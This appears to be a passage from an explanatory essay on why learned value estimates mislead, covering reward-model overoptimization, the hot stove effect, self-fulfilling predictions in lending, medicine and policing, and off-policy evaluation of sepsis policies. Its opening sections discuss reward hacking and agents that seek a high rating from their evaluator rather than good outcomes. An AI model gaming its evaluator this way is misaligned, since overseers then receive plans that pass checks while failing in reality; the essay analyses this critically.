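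Developers already limit optimization in several ways. Gao and colleagues tried a penalty for moving away from the original policy, and found that it worked much like stopping the training early. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies a softer form of best-of-n sampling, which favours high-scoring samples without always choosing the highest. These methods all give up some of the benefit of a capable optimizer, so developers will face pressure to relax them.

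More search made KataGo harder to exploit, but language models often gave worse answers when they sampled more. A Go program that looks further ahead can reach positions where the rules decide the result, so it relies less on its estimates. Sampling more answers gives the reward model more chances to be wrong without adding evidence about their quality. Extra search is therefore more likely to help a planner if it tests plans against something reliable than if it only applies the same evaluator to more plans.

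### Retraining the evaluator on what the search finds

An overrated plan is a useful training example once someone recognizes it. Gao and colleagues calculated what retraining might achieve if developers divided the optimization into k equal stages and trained a new reward model on fresh judgments before each one. The formula for reinforcement learning becomes

gain = d(α − β log d + β log k).

With α = 1, β = 0.25 and d = 10, the gain rises from 4.2 with one stage to 7.7 with four. These figures are a projection, not an experimental result. The projection assumes that α and β stay the same after each retraining, and it can't hold for an unlimited number of stages. Retraining also doesn't change the effect of ordinary noise.

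The Go experiments tested retraining directly, with less encouraging results. KataGo learned to handle each attack it had faced, but new versions of the attack kept working. Go was also a favourable case, because KataGo's developers could be certain after every lost game that an estimate had been wrong. People who judge an AI system's plans may not notice a bad one, and with the power grid they might find out only when it causes a blackout.

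The Go adversaries, however, could practise against a fixed copy of KataGo for as long as they needed. An agent whose evaluator keeps learning has less time to exploit any one mistake, if the mistake shows up in the agent's experience and the agent survives it.

### Agents that don't seek high evaluations

Some alignment researchers reject any design in which an agent aims to find the plan with the highest rating. Such an agent is like an engineer who wants an inspector to approve a bridge, rather than one who wants the bridge to stand. Both engineers will usually build sound bridges, because sound bridges usually pass. But if an unsound design would fool the inspector, the engineer who wants approval would be glad to find it, while the one who cares about the bridge would want to avoid it. A stricter inspector makes such designs rarer but does not change what either engineer is looking for.

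On this view, using estimates to compare plans is harmless enough. People think of a few plans and pick the one that seems best, without searching every possible plan for whatever would impress them most. They can also recognize that their judgment is fallible and avoid situations that would distort it, such as negotiating while drunk. An agent that cared about results in this way could still overrate a plan without trying to.

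This distinction matters, but motives can't be the whole answer. Best-of-n sampling has no motives, and it still selects outputs that the reward model overrates. An agent that sincerely wants the bridge to stand will also tend to choose an overrated design if it compares a million designs and builds the one with the highest estimate. Its motives help only if they change how it searches, for example by leading it to consider fewer designs or to test a design independently when its estimate looks too good.

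Opponents of this view add that planning against a learned evaluator may be unavoidable for the hardest tasks, where an agent has no examples to copy and can't practise. They would keep the evaluator and have it track its own uncertainty, so that it no longer gives confident high scores to plans unlike anything in its experience. Yu and colleagues use a simple version of this, a penalty that worked best on the kind of question it was trained on. It worked much less well on mixed reasoning, where accuracy still fell from 18.5 to 11.0 percent as the number of answers grew.

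## Why do wrong estimates often go uncorrected?

An agent that keeps learning can correct a mistake only if the mistake shows up in its experience, and acting on an estimate often prevents this. A diner who never goes back after one bad meal won't find out whether that meal was unusual, whereas someone who has an unusually good first meal will go back and soon learn what the food is normally like. *Entrenchment* occurs when a wrong estimate persists because acting on it prevents or distorts the evidence that would correct it.

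### The hot stove effect

A learner that repeats what has worked will keep testing the options it overestimates and avoid the ones it underestimates, so it tends to correct its overestimates but not its underestimates. In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) call this asymmetry the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, not even a cold one.

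Suppose an option's true value is 0, and each trial gives a result drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The learner tries the option once. If the result is positive, it tries once more and averages the two results. If the result is negative, it never tries the option again.

| First result | Average after one trial | Average final estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Positive (half the time) | +0.80 | +0.40 |
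| Negative (half the time) | −0.80 | −0.80 |

The second trial averages 0, so it halves the lucky learners' average error. The unlucky learners get no second trial, so their error remains. The average final estimate is (0.40 − 0.80)/2 = −0.20, and 62.5 percent of learners end up with an estimate below 0, even though none of them made a mistake in recording or averaging the results.

Wrongly avoiding an option does no harm if it and the alternative are both worth 0, but the learner can lose a lot if the avoided option is better. Suppose the option is worth 0.5 and the alternative is a sure 0. The learner keeps choosing the option while its average result is above 0, and switches permanently to the alternative once the average falls to 0 or below. Even with unlimited time, it has a 47 percent chance of giving up on the better option, and in most of those cases it does so after the first trial.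 The opposite mistake is temporary, because the learner is certain to eventually abandon an option worth −0.5, however lucky the early results are.

Denrell and March show that this kind of learning is biased against risky and novel options. If the results in the first example varied five times as much, the average final estimate would be −1 instead of −0.20. A new option has no record of good results to offset a bad start. People and organisations may therefore seem to dislike risk only because they learned from experience collected in this way.

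*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) cites experimental support for the effect in individuals and describes research that uses it to explain why people underestimate how trustworthy others are. Someone who distrusts a stranger and avoids them never finds out that the stranger would have been honest. Online reviews can work the same way. If shoppers avoid products with poor reviews, those products get few new reviews, so the poor reviews continue to dominate the average.

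### Learners who only cut back

The bias can appear even if the learner still tries the option occasionally. A company that thinks poorly of one university's graduates may still hire a few when it can't fill its posts from elsewhere. Denrell considers a learner that tries an option twice, then ten more times if the average is positive but only once more if it is negative. The option's payoffs again have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

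If the first two results average +1, ten more trials reduce the expected average to 2/12, or about 0.17. If they average −1, one more trial raises it only to −2/3. Across all possible starts, the final average has a mean of −0.14, and about 59 percent of learners end up below 0.

In general, if the learner starts with k trials and then takes h more after a positive average or l more after a negative one, the final estimate is too low by

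σ√k (h − l) / ( √(2π) (k + l)(k + h) ),

where σ is the standard deviation of a single result. The bias is zero if h equals l, and it changes sign if the learner takes more trials after a bad start. An inspector who rechecks only the factories that did badly will tend to overestimate factories. Denrell proves that the direction of the bias doesn't depend on the normal distribution. It holds whenever a better start always leads to more trials, and also for learners that give recent results more weight. The bias disappears as the number of trials grows after good and bad starts alike.

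A learner that uses Bayes' rule gives less weight to small samples, but this avoids only part of the problem. Suppose the true values of many options follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the learner knows this. It tries each option once, and a second time only if the first result is positive. Its final estimates average exactly 0, so they have no overall bias, but 58 percent of them are below 0. The average is still 0 because the other 42 percent are, on average, further from 0. Denrell proves that, with normal distributions, most Bayesian learners will underestimate in this sense whenever better early beliefs lead to more trials.

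These Bayesian estimates are calibrated, and they make the best use of the evidence the learner has. But some of the low ones belong to good options that had an unlucky first trial, and the learner doesn't find out which because it chose not to collect more evidence about them.

### Too low on average, too high at the top

Most agents choose among several options, so one option's results also affect how often the agent tries the others. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias and How to Correct for It*, prove that the downward bias persists under two conditions:

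- Better past results never make the agent less likely to pick an option, if everything else is the same.
- When the agent doesn't pick an option, that option's past results have no influence on which of the others it picks.

At any time fixed in advance, the expected average of each option's results is then no higher than its true value. The two are equal only if the number of times the agent tries the option doesn't depend on its results. The theorem covers an agent that always picks the option with the highest average, as well as several common exploration rules. With only two options, the first condition is enough.

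This seems to contradict the optimizer's curse, which makes the highest estimate too high, but a small example by Nie and colleagues shows how both can be true. An agent tries two options once each, then retries the one with the better result, or option 1 if they tie. Suppose both options succeed half the time. The table lists the four equally likely outcomes of the first two trials and averages over the result of the third.

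| First results (option 1, option 2) | Third trial | Average for option 1 | Average for option 2 | Higher average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success, success | Option 1 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Success, failure | Option 1 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| Failure, success | Option 2 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Failure, failure | Option 1 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| Mean of the four | | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.69 |

Across runs, each option's average is too low by about 0.06, but the higher of the two averages is too high by about 0.19. The direction of the bias someone sees therefore depends on whether they check the same option in every run or whichever option looks best.

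Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, separate three causes of bias in an option's average result. Trying an option more often after good results pushes its average down. Reporting an option because it did well pushes the reported average up, and so does stopping the experiment because the results are good. For example, if someone tosses a fair coin until the first head, the recorded share of heads averages 0.69.

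For an option chosen in advance, they derive an exact formula:

bias = − covariance( average result, number of trials ) / expected number of trials

The covariance is positive and the bias negative if high averages tend to go with many trials, as in the hot stove effect. With the coin, high averages go with few tosses, so the bias is positive. Shin and colleagues call the earlier paper's result misleading for practitioners, because a scientist who read it might assume that a promising treatment's observed effect is an underestimate. If the trial stopped early because the treatment looked good, the observed effect may be an overestimate.

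An agent will keep choosing the option with the highest estimate, so if that estimate is too high, further results will probably correct it. Estimates that are too low persist because the agent rarely tries those options.

### One failed trial becomes a rule

When an agent generalizes, a bad result with one option can also lower its estimates for others, so it can reject options it has never tried. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested language-model agents on 20 new text games with hidden rules. The agents played each game several times and could use what they had learned in earlier attempts.

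In GemForge, players combine ingredients and gems to make more valuable gems. One agent used Claude Opus 5 with EvoTest, a method that rewrites the agent's instructions after each attempt. The agent tried only one fusion of higher-level gems, jade with opal, and got worthless slag. The instructions for its fifth attempt prohibited fusing gems of the second or third level. This ruled out many combinations it had never tested, including one that would have worked.

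The instructions contained no estimates, but they had the same effect as a very low estimate for every fusion of that kind. They also presented the rule as certain, although it rested on one failure. An agent that had kept the full record could have seen how little evidence there was. Li and colleagues suggest linking each rule to the events behind it, so the agent can review those events when it gets new results.

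This case shows how rewritten instructions can go beyond the evidence, but the examples don't show how often they do. The case also doesn't establish that summarizing experience caused the difference in overall scores between EvoTest and a method that keeps complete records. The agent scored 46, 81, 83, 83 and 83, so it had stopped improving before its fifth attempt, and the rule in those instructions can't explain why.

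The overall scores are mixed too. With the model Kimi K3, keeping complete records gave a higher average peak score than EvoTest (63.3 against 62.4), but with Claude Opus 5, EvoTest scored higher (66.1 against 60.9).

A similar failure occurred without EvoTest. Another agent using Claude Opus 5 saw one fusion fail, wrote "never combine tier-3 gems", and treated its list of recipes as complete. It kept repeating a plan that scored 426, although the best possible score was 791.

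Li and colleagues also compared agents with the three highest-scoring people in each game. After a drop in score, the people set a new personal record on their next attempt 33 percent of the time, and the agents 22 percent. This may mean people explore more after a setback. But Li and colleagues had picked these people for their high peak scores, which makes new records more likely, and they call the comparison descriptive, not causal.

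### Predictions that change what they predict

In the examples so far, the option's true value stayed the same and the learner failed to discover it. A prediction can also change the outcome it is about. *We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions* (Khosrowi, Ahlers and van Basshuysen, 2025) calls such predictions *performative*, because they steer the world towards some outcomes rather than others.

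Suppose a bank predicts how likely each borrower is to default and charges riskier borrowers more interest, which makes it harder for them to repay. For one group, the actual chance of default is 0.1 plus half the predicted chance. The bank starts with a prediction of 0.4 and updates it each year to match the group's actual default rate.

| Year | Predicted chance of default | Actual chance |
|---|---|---|
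| 1 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.225 |
| Eventually | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The predicted default rate settles at 20 percent, which is exactly right under the bank's current lending policy, so more data from that policy will only confirm it. But half of these defaults happen because the prediction led the bank to charge a higher interest rate. On the terms the bank offers its safest borrowers, only 10 percent of the group would default.

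Value estimates are especially prone to this effect because acting on them can change the policy they describe. An estimate can therefore be correct for the agent's current policy and still help keep a bad policy in place, because it doesn't include what would happen under a different one.

### When a medical prediction comes true because doctors act on it

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, describe a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so the hospital decides to reserve it for patients who are likely to live longest. A model trained on past records predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they stop getting radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond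 better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds it from the patients it would have helped.

The paper gives no figures for this example, but suppose there are 100 patients with each kind of tumour and the hospital used to treat them all.

| Tumour | Model's prediction | Survivors when everyone is treated | Survivors under the new policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 60% | 60 | 60 |
| Fast-growing | 40% | 40 | 20 |

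The new policy causes 20 more deaths within six months, but a common check would suggest that the model had improved. Its AUC, which measures ranking, rises from 0.60 to 0.71 if ties count as half. This happens because the gap between the two groups has grown, which makes it easier to tell who will survive.

The reverse can happen when a prediction leads doctors to help. Suppose that, without treatment, 10 of 100 low-risk patients and 30 of 100 high-risk patients would have a heart attack. Doctors give the high-risk group a drug that halves their risk. This prevents 15 heart attacks, but the AUC falls from 0.66 to 0.56 because the two groups' risks are now closer. A hospital that judged models by AUC would keep the harmful model and might withdraw the useful one.

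Calibration, by contrast, would show that something had changed in the radiotherapy example, because the model predicts 40 percent survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20 percent survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove more generally that if a model is calibrated on the old records and doctors then use it to decide on treatment, it stays calibrated only if, in every group of patients, either the treatment policy stayed the same or the treatment has no effect.

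The proof rests on a simple identity. For each group,

change in survival = (new share treated − old share treated) × effect of treatment.

If the model's prediction matched survival both before and after, then survival did not change, so one of the two factors must be zero. In the example, the change is (0 − 1) × 0.20 = −0.20. So a model that stays calibrated has not improved anyone's outcome by changing their treatment. If it loses calibration, it may have helped or harmed patients, and we can't tell which from the loss alone.

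The usual response to poor calibration is to retrain the model on recent data, which in this case would hide the problem. The retrained model would predict 20 percent survival for patients with fast-growing tumours. Those patients would still get no radiotherapy and 20 percent would survive, so every later check would show that the model is well calibrated.

The proofs assume that the hospital previously treated everyone or no one, that the model divides patients into two groups, and that a fixed threshold decides who gets treatment. Real hospitals are more complicated. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also ran simulations, in which harmful models appeared without extreme treatment effects, and some harmful policies raised the AUC by more than 0.1. The simulations show that the problem can arise without unusual conditions, but they don't measure how often it occurs in hospitals. The researchers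 cite prognostic scores for small-cell lung cancer as a real case in which doctors treat patients with a poor outlook less aggressively.

An estimate that was right when a hospital began acting on it can also become wrong later without anyone noticing. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives a hypothetical example about ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A hospital doesn't offer ECMO to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10 percent, and this rule excludes people who have had a stem-cell transplant. If the technology improves enough to save some of them, the hospital's own records won't show it.

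A self-fulfilling prediction can prevent learning even when it doesn't change the outcome. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* calls such predictions "operative". Suppose doctors withdraw treatment because they expect a patient to die, and the patient would have died even with treatment. The prediction was correct, but the death isn't evidence for it, because a patient who could have survived with treatment would also have died once it was withdrawn.

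*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced and looking for cases where doctors treated patients despite a poor prediction. The first keeps a model's own effects from counting as evidence that it was right, but it leaves less data to learn from. The second can supply the missing evidence, although doctors may have made these exceptions for patients who were healthier in ways the records don't show.

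### Sending police where police have found crime

A similar loop can arise when a city uses records of past crime to decide where to send police. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), Ensign and colleagues model it with an urn of coloured balls:

1. The urn starts with some red balls for past incidents in area A and some black ones for area B.
2. Each day, the department draws a ball at random, puts it back, and sends a patrol to the area with that colour.
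3. If the patrol discovers a crime, the department adds another ball of the same colour.

Suppose both areas have the same crime rate and the urn starts with one ball of each colour. A classic result about such urns implies that the long-run share of patrols sent to area A is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 percent. Early luck decides this share, and later evidence doesn't correct it because the department keeps recording more crime in the area it patrols more.

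If patrols would discover a crime on 11 percent of visits to area A and 10 percent of visits to area B, A eventually gets nearly all the patrols, although it has only 52 percent of the crime. But this takes an extremely long time. In an urn model that starts with equal numbers of balls for A and B, and ignoring luck, B's count would have to grow by a factor of about 3.5 billion before A got 90 percent of the patrols. If A's rate were twice B's, B's count would have to grow only ninefold. For areas with similar crime rates, early luck and biases in the original records are therefore the more realistic problem.

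Ensign and colleagues also give a correction, which gives less weight to discoveries in areas that police visit often. Suppose police make 800 visits to area A and 200 to area B, and discover crimes on 10 percent of visits to each. The raw counts are 80 and 20, but dividing by visits gives 0.1 for both.

Residents' crime reports also weaken the loop, because people can call the police no matter where the patrols are. According to Ensign and colleagues, these reports reduce the runaway effect but don't remove it. Suppose A has twice as much crime as B, and an area that got every patrol would produce as many discoveries as reports. A's share of patrols then settles at about 73 percent, compared with its 67 percent share of crime. That distortion is far smaller than if every patrol went to A.

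In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) argue that most systems that predict where crime will happen rely mainly on crimes reported by the public, such as burglary and robbery, rather than on arrests, so any feedback would send police towards places where people ask for them. They were responding partly to a simulation by Kristian Lum and William Isaac, which they describe as based on drug arrests in Oakland. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replies that the simulation used a version of the police department's crime reports. But a police crime report doesn't always start with a call from a resident, so the important question is who first noticed the crime.

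Brantingham and colleagues also analysed arrests from a randomized trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department. Each day, officers received a map of 20 small areas to patrol, selected by either an algorithm or a human analyst, with the choice between the two made at random. Each ethnic group's share of arrests did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days. Arrests roughly doubled inside the algorithm's areas, but more crime also occurred there, and the number of arrests per crime was similar or lower.

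This is evidence that the algorithm did not make arrests more biased than the analysts' maps did. It can't show whether both were biased, as Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge. It is also weak evidence about runaway feedback, which could take years to build up, because each division took part for less than eight months. Brantingham and colleagues add that pessimism may be justified if a system uses arrests or crimes that police have discretion over. R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* notes that the 2015 study reporting the software's success in Los Angeles had several authors with a financial stake in PredPol, the company behind the software.

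### Which errors can exploration fix?

Exploration, which means sometimes trying an option that doesn't have the highest estimate, can fix errors that persist because evidence is missing. If the learner that gave up on the option worth 0.5 retried it every twentieth turn, the average of many results would approach 0.5, and the learner would eventually go back to choosing that option. The GemForge agent could have tried a few of the fusions that its rule excluded. A police department could send some patrols to randomly chosen places and compare how much crime they discovered per visit.

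In medicine, a randomized trial can serve as exploration. If the hospital gave radiotherapy to 50 patients with fast-growing tumours and withheld it from 50 others, the expected difference in survival would be 20 percentage points, with a standard error of about 9. That would probably be enough to suggest that the treatment works, but not to measure its effect precisely. To test whether using a prediction model helps patients, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend giving the model to some randomly chosen caregivers and not others, then comparing their patients' outcomes. Neither the model's AUC nor its calibration can establish whether it helps.

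Exploration doesn't help if the agent records the results wrongly or measures the wrong thing. If officers record minor offences in one area and overlook them in another, random patrols will reproduce the difference. The boat in the racing game would still circle, because its score measures the wrong thing. More trials also can't help an agent distinguish two situations that its description treats as the same.

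Some outcomes depend on what many people do at once, so a small experiment can give the wrong answer. If all the other customers of a bank expect it to fail and withdraw their money, a customer who leaves theirs in will probably lose it. That customer learns what happens when one person keeps their money in the bank and the others don't, but not whether the bank would have survived if everyone had. The lending example is easier to test, because the bank can offer a few borrowers better terms and see how many repay.

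Random exploration is also unlikely to reach mistakes that appear only after a long series of unusual moves, such as the one exploited by the ring attack on KataGo. Some actions are too dangerous to try even once. An agent can't safely test its estimate that an action would destroy it, so if that estimate is too pessimistic, it may never be corrected.

Denrell and March found that learners who adapt more slowly, less precisely or with a less reliable memory are more willing to take up risky and new options. These learners are less likely to reject a good option after a bad start, but more likely to persist with a bad one.

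## How far can value estimates drawn from medical records be trusted?

A hospital can't let a program experiment with treatments on patients, so researchers who want to learn a treatment policy usually start from records of what doctors did and how their patients fared. But the new policy would treat some patients differently, and the records don't show how those patients would have fared under it. Researchers therefore have to judge the policy by off-policy evaluation, which estimates its value from data gathered under the doctors' policy.

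A critic's value estimates are a poor measure of the policy it produced, because the policy consists of the actions that the critic rated highest. In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, Rhee (2026) trained treatment policies on stroke patients' records about 450 times. The critics' estimates of the policies' value were 5 to 131 times as large as those from a separate evaluation.

### Importance weighting

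One way to evaluate a policy is to give more weight to the patients whose doctors did what the policy recommends. Suppose 100 patients look alike in the records. Doctors gave a drug to 20 of them, of whom 16 survived, and withheld it from the other 80, of whom 48 survived. The policy being evaluated would give the drug to everyone.

1. For each patient, divide the probability that the new policy would choose the recorded treatment by the probability that doctors would. This gives 1/0.2 = 5 for a treated patient and 0/0.8 = 0 for an untreated one.
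2. Multiply each patient's return by this weight. If survival counts as 1 and death as 0, the total is 16 × 5 = 80.
3. Divide by the number of patients, which gives 0.8.

The 20 treated patients stand in for all 100. If treatment involves several decisions, the weight is the product of the ratios for each one:

w = π(a₁|s₁)/π_b(a₁|s₁) × π(a₂|s₂)/π_b(a₂|s₂) × …

Here π is the new policy and π_b is the doctors' policy. Two decisions that the new policy always makes, but that doctors make only a fifth of the time, give a weight of 25.

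The estimate is right on average, but it can be far off for any one set of records. Suppose doctors usually treat a fifth of patients but happened to treat 30 of these 100, and 24 of the 30 survived. The estimated survival rate is then 24 × 5/100 = 1.2, or 120 percent. *Weighted importance sampling* divides by the total weight, here 150, instead of the number of patients, and gets 0.8 again. This version is somewhat biased in small samples, but its estimate always stays within the range of the observed returns.

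### Fitted Q-evaluation

Another method trains a new critic to predict returns under the policy in question:

1. Start with an estimate of 0 for every state and action.
2. For each recorded step, compute the target r + γQ̂(s′, π(s′)), where π(s′) is the treatment the new policy would choose next, whatever the doctor chose.
3. Train the critic to predict these targets from the state and the treatment the patient received.
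4. Recompute the targets with the new estimates, and repeat until the estimates settle.
5. For each patient's starting state, take the estimate for the policy's first treatment, and average these estimates.

Suppose the policy gives drug A on the first day and fluids on the second. Among patients in stable condition on the second day, 80 percent survive with fluids and 60 percent without. Ignoring discounting, the first round assigns fluids in the stable state a value of 0.8. If drug A always leads to that state, the second round also assigns drug A a value of 0.8. It does so even if every patient who received drug A went without fluids the next day, whereas importance weighting would assign all those patients a weight of zero.

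If doctors rarely chose the policy's treatment in some state, fitted Q-evaluation's estimate there can contain a large extrapolation error, and bootstrapping passes the error back to earlier decisions. Even so, its estimates are a big improvement on the original critic's. According to Rhee, a 2021 comparison by Tang and Wiens found a correlation of 0.89 for fitted Q-evaluation's ranking of policies, compared with less than 0.3 for rankings based on the critics' own estimates.

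### How many patients count?

A policy that always recommends exactly one treatment gets evidence, under importance weighting, only from patients whose doctors followed it at every step. In *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019) call the number of such patients the *effective sample size*. When the weights vary, statisticians commonly use a more general formula:

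(Σw)² / Σw²

If 25 patients have equal weights and the rest have none, the effective sample size is 25. If one patient has a weight of 50 and fifty others each have a weight of 1, the effective sample size is only 3.9, because one patient largely determines the estimate.

The effective sample size shrinks quickly as treatment gets longer. If doctors agree with the policy on 70 percent of decisions, independently each time, they agree with it on 13 decisions in a row for about 1 percent of patients.

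Doctors treat the low blood pressure caused by sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) learned a policy for these treatments from the records of 19,275 intensive-care patients, setting aside 3,855 of them for testing. On average, only 25 of the test patients had a weight above zero, so only those 25 counted toward the estimate of the policy's value. If a fifth of such patients die, a death rate estimated from 25 of them has a standard error of 8 percentage points, compared with 0.6 for all 3,855.

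The 25 patients also had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 four-hour periods compared with 13 for all patients. Even for a policy that always chose the doctors' most common treatment, the evaluation could use only 167 of the 3,855 patients. The effective sample size is larger for a policy that allows several treatments in each state, which is one reason Gottesman and colleagues recommend evaluating such policies.

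Other estimation methods also gave implausible values. Importance weighting without division by the total weight gave values many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to +100. A model of patients built from the training data gave the learned policy a value of about 70, although a policy under which nobody died would be worth about 50. A value of 70 would be possible only if all the patients survived and their stays became much shorter. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) describes a critic trained too long on sepsis records, whose estimates were also far too high for a patient a few hours from death.

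### The AI Clinician

The best-known policy of this kind is the AI Clinician, which Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues described in *Nature Medicine* in 2018. According to *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019), it uses 48 variables to describe a patient in each four-hour period. It chooses among 25 treatments, which combine five levels of fluids with five of vasopressors, to maximize 90-day survival. Its estimated value was higher than that of the doctors' policy, and mortality was lowest among patients whose treatment was close to its recommendations.

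The second finding is weak evidence. Gottesman and colleagues drew the same kind of graph for their own learned policy, and mortality was again lowest where doctors had given the recommended dose. But the graph looked much the same for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anyone. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, and most of the recommended doses were tiny compared with the largest ones. The gap between a patient's actual dose and the recommended one therefore mostly reflected how much treatment they had received, and so how ill they were. Komorowski and two of his co-authors on the AI Clinician also co-wrote the Gottesman paper.

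Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) examined the first finding in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. The AI Clinician's developers had sorted patients into 750 states, built a model of how treatments moved patients between them, and computed the best policy for that model. They did this 500 times and kept the policy with the highest estimated value, which makes that estimate prone to the optimizer's curse. They also tested the policy on a second set of records, from Philips Healthcare, though Jeter and colleagues question how the developers selected those patients.

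The most damaging evidence came from the original paper's own results, in which a policy of giving no fluids or vasopressors scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 runs. Few people would believe that intensive-care patients with sepsis do better without either treatment, so the evaluation method was probably at fault.

Jeter and colleagues then rebuilt the method using the records of 5,366 patients who had all received both treatments. The best policy's estimated value corresponded to a death rate of about 30 percent, whereas 40 percent of the patients had actually died. Yet for one patient, it recommended no treatment during several hours of dangerously low blood pressure. A policy with a high estimated value can therefore give bad advice, though this one example does not show how often. The policy also differed from the AI Clinician because Jeter and colleagues did not have the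 original code, chose sicker patients, and used one-hour periods instead of four-hour ones.

### Why no treatment can look best

Gottesman and colleagues had seen the same thing in their own data. With one weighted method, never treating anyone seemed to beat every other policy, including the doctors'. That estimate was based only on patients who had received no treatment, and they were less ill to begin with.

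*Confounding* occurs when something affects both the treatment and the outcome, and the analysis doesn't account for it. Suppose 100 patients have the same recorded state, but doctors at the bedside can see that 50 of them are sicker. They treat 45 of the sicker patients and 5 of the others.

| | Survival with treatment | Survival without treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Sicker patients | 50% | 40% |
| Less sick patients | 90% | 80% |
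| Average in the records | 54% | 76% |
| Average if everyone had the same treatment | 70% | 60% |

A treatment can raise every patient's chance of survival by 10 percentage points and still appear, in medical records, to lower it by 22. In one such case, importance weighting and fitted Q-evaluation both wrongly estimate survival at 54 percent with treatment and 76 percent without. More records of the same kind would make these estimates more precise without correcting them.

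Confounding of this kind is likely in sepsis records. *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals* (2023) points out that doctors probably used information missing from the database. In *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021) found that learned policies were biased against aggressive treatment because the patients who receive it are more likely to die.

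The bias can also go in the opposite direction. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) notes that doctors often stop vasopressors because they are moving a patient to comfort care, not because the patient has improved. The records don't label this decision, so stopping the drug can look deadlier than it is. Some of these patients may also die because doctors expected them to and withdrew treatment. Researchers therefore can't correct the estimates just by adding a bonus for aggressive treatment.

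### When random doses beat the doctors

Luo, Pan and colleagues tested evaluation methods on a much larger scale in *Position* (2024). They used sepsis records to compare ten policies on nine measures, with 13 patient groups, three rewards and five repetitions, making 17,550 evaluations in total. Some policies were deliberately naive, such as choosing doses at random or always giving the maximum.

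The table shows results for one reward, which subtracts a risk score at each step and a further point if the patient dies. Values closer to zero are better. The actual average return under the doctors' treatment was −4.39.

| Policy | Weighted importance sampling | Doubly robust estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Random doses | −3.84 | −0.35 |
| No drugs | −4.58 | −1.55 |
| Maximum doses | −4.62 | −0.19 |
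| Imitation of doctors | −4.22 | −0.36 |
| Deep Q-network | −3.79 | −0.14 |
| Conservative Q-learning (CQL) | −4.10 | −0.71 |

Under weighted importance sampling, random doses scored higher than both the doctors and CQL. A *doubly robust* estimate combines importance weights with a learned value model, and is right on average if either the doctors' probabilities or the value model is correct. On this estimate, every policy scored far above the doctors, including the one that gave no drugs, and maximum doses ranked second. Probably neither the probabilities nor the value model was accurate enough. The deep Q-network scored well on both measures, but it rarely chose the doses that doctors had chosen.

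One source of error is that researchers have to estimate from the records how likely doctors were to choose each treatment. Luo and colleagues found that these estimates were least accurate where the probabilities were small, which is where the weights are largest. If doctors choose a treatment 2 percent of the time and the estimate is 1 percent, the weight is twice what it should be. Recalibrating the probabilities made the problem worse because it moved more of them close to zero and produced even larger weights.

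Random doses didn't always score best. When the reward depended only on whether the patient survived, the learned policies generally scored higher than the naive ones. CQL also did well for patients whose risk was falling quickly but unevenly, with an estimated return of −1.9 compared with the doctors' −3.41. That advantage might be real, but the estimate comes from the same method that favoured random doses overall. The experiments discredit the evaluations more than the policies, since a good policy could also get a misleading score.

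### Errors in timing

Jeter and colleagues raised another problem, which comes from summarizing a patient's condition in four-hour periods. If a patient's blood pressure collapses and a doctor restores it with a vasopressor within one period, the summary can show normal blood pressure and a dose of vasopressor, as if the patient hadn't needed the drug.

Suppose 100 patients have low blood pressure at the start of a period and all receive the drug. Half of them return to normal pressure before the period ends, and 90 percent of those survive, compared with 50 percent of the others. If the record keeps only the last blood pressure reading of the period, a critic learns a value of 0.9 for giving the drug at normal pressure and 0.5 for giving it at low pressure. But the doctor had to decide before knowing who would respond, when the value of giving the drug was 0.7. The records contain no evidence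 about giving it to patients whose pressure was normal beforehand.

Testing on other patients won't reveal this error if researchers prepare the test records in the same way. Among the new patients, 90 percent of those with "normal" pressure who got the drug will survive, as the critic predicts. The critic's predictions are accurate when the records include the result of the treatment, but at the bedside the program has to choose before that result exists. A fair test would give the critic only measurements taken before each decision.

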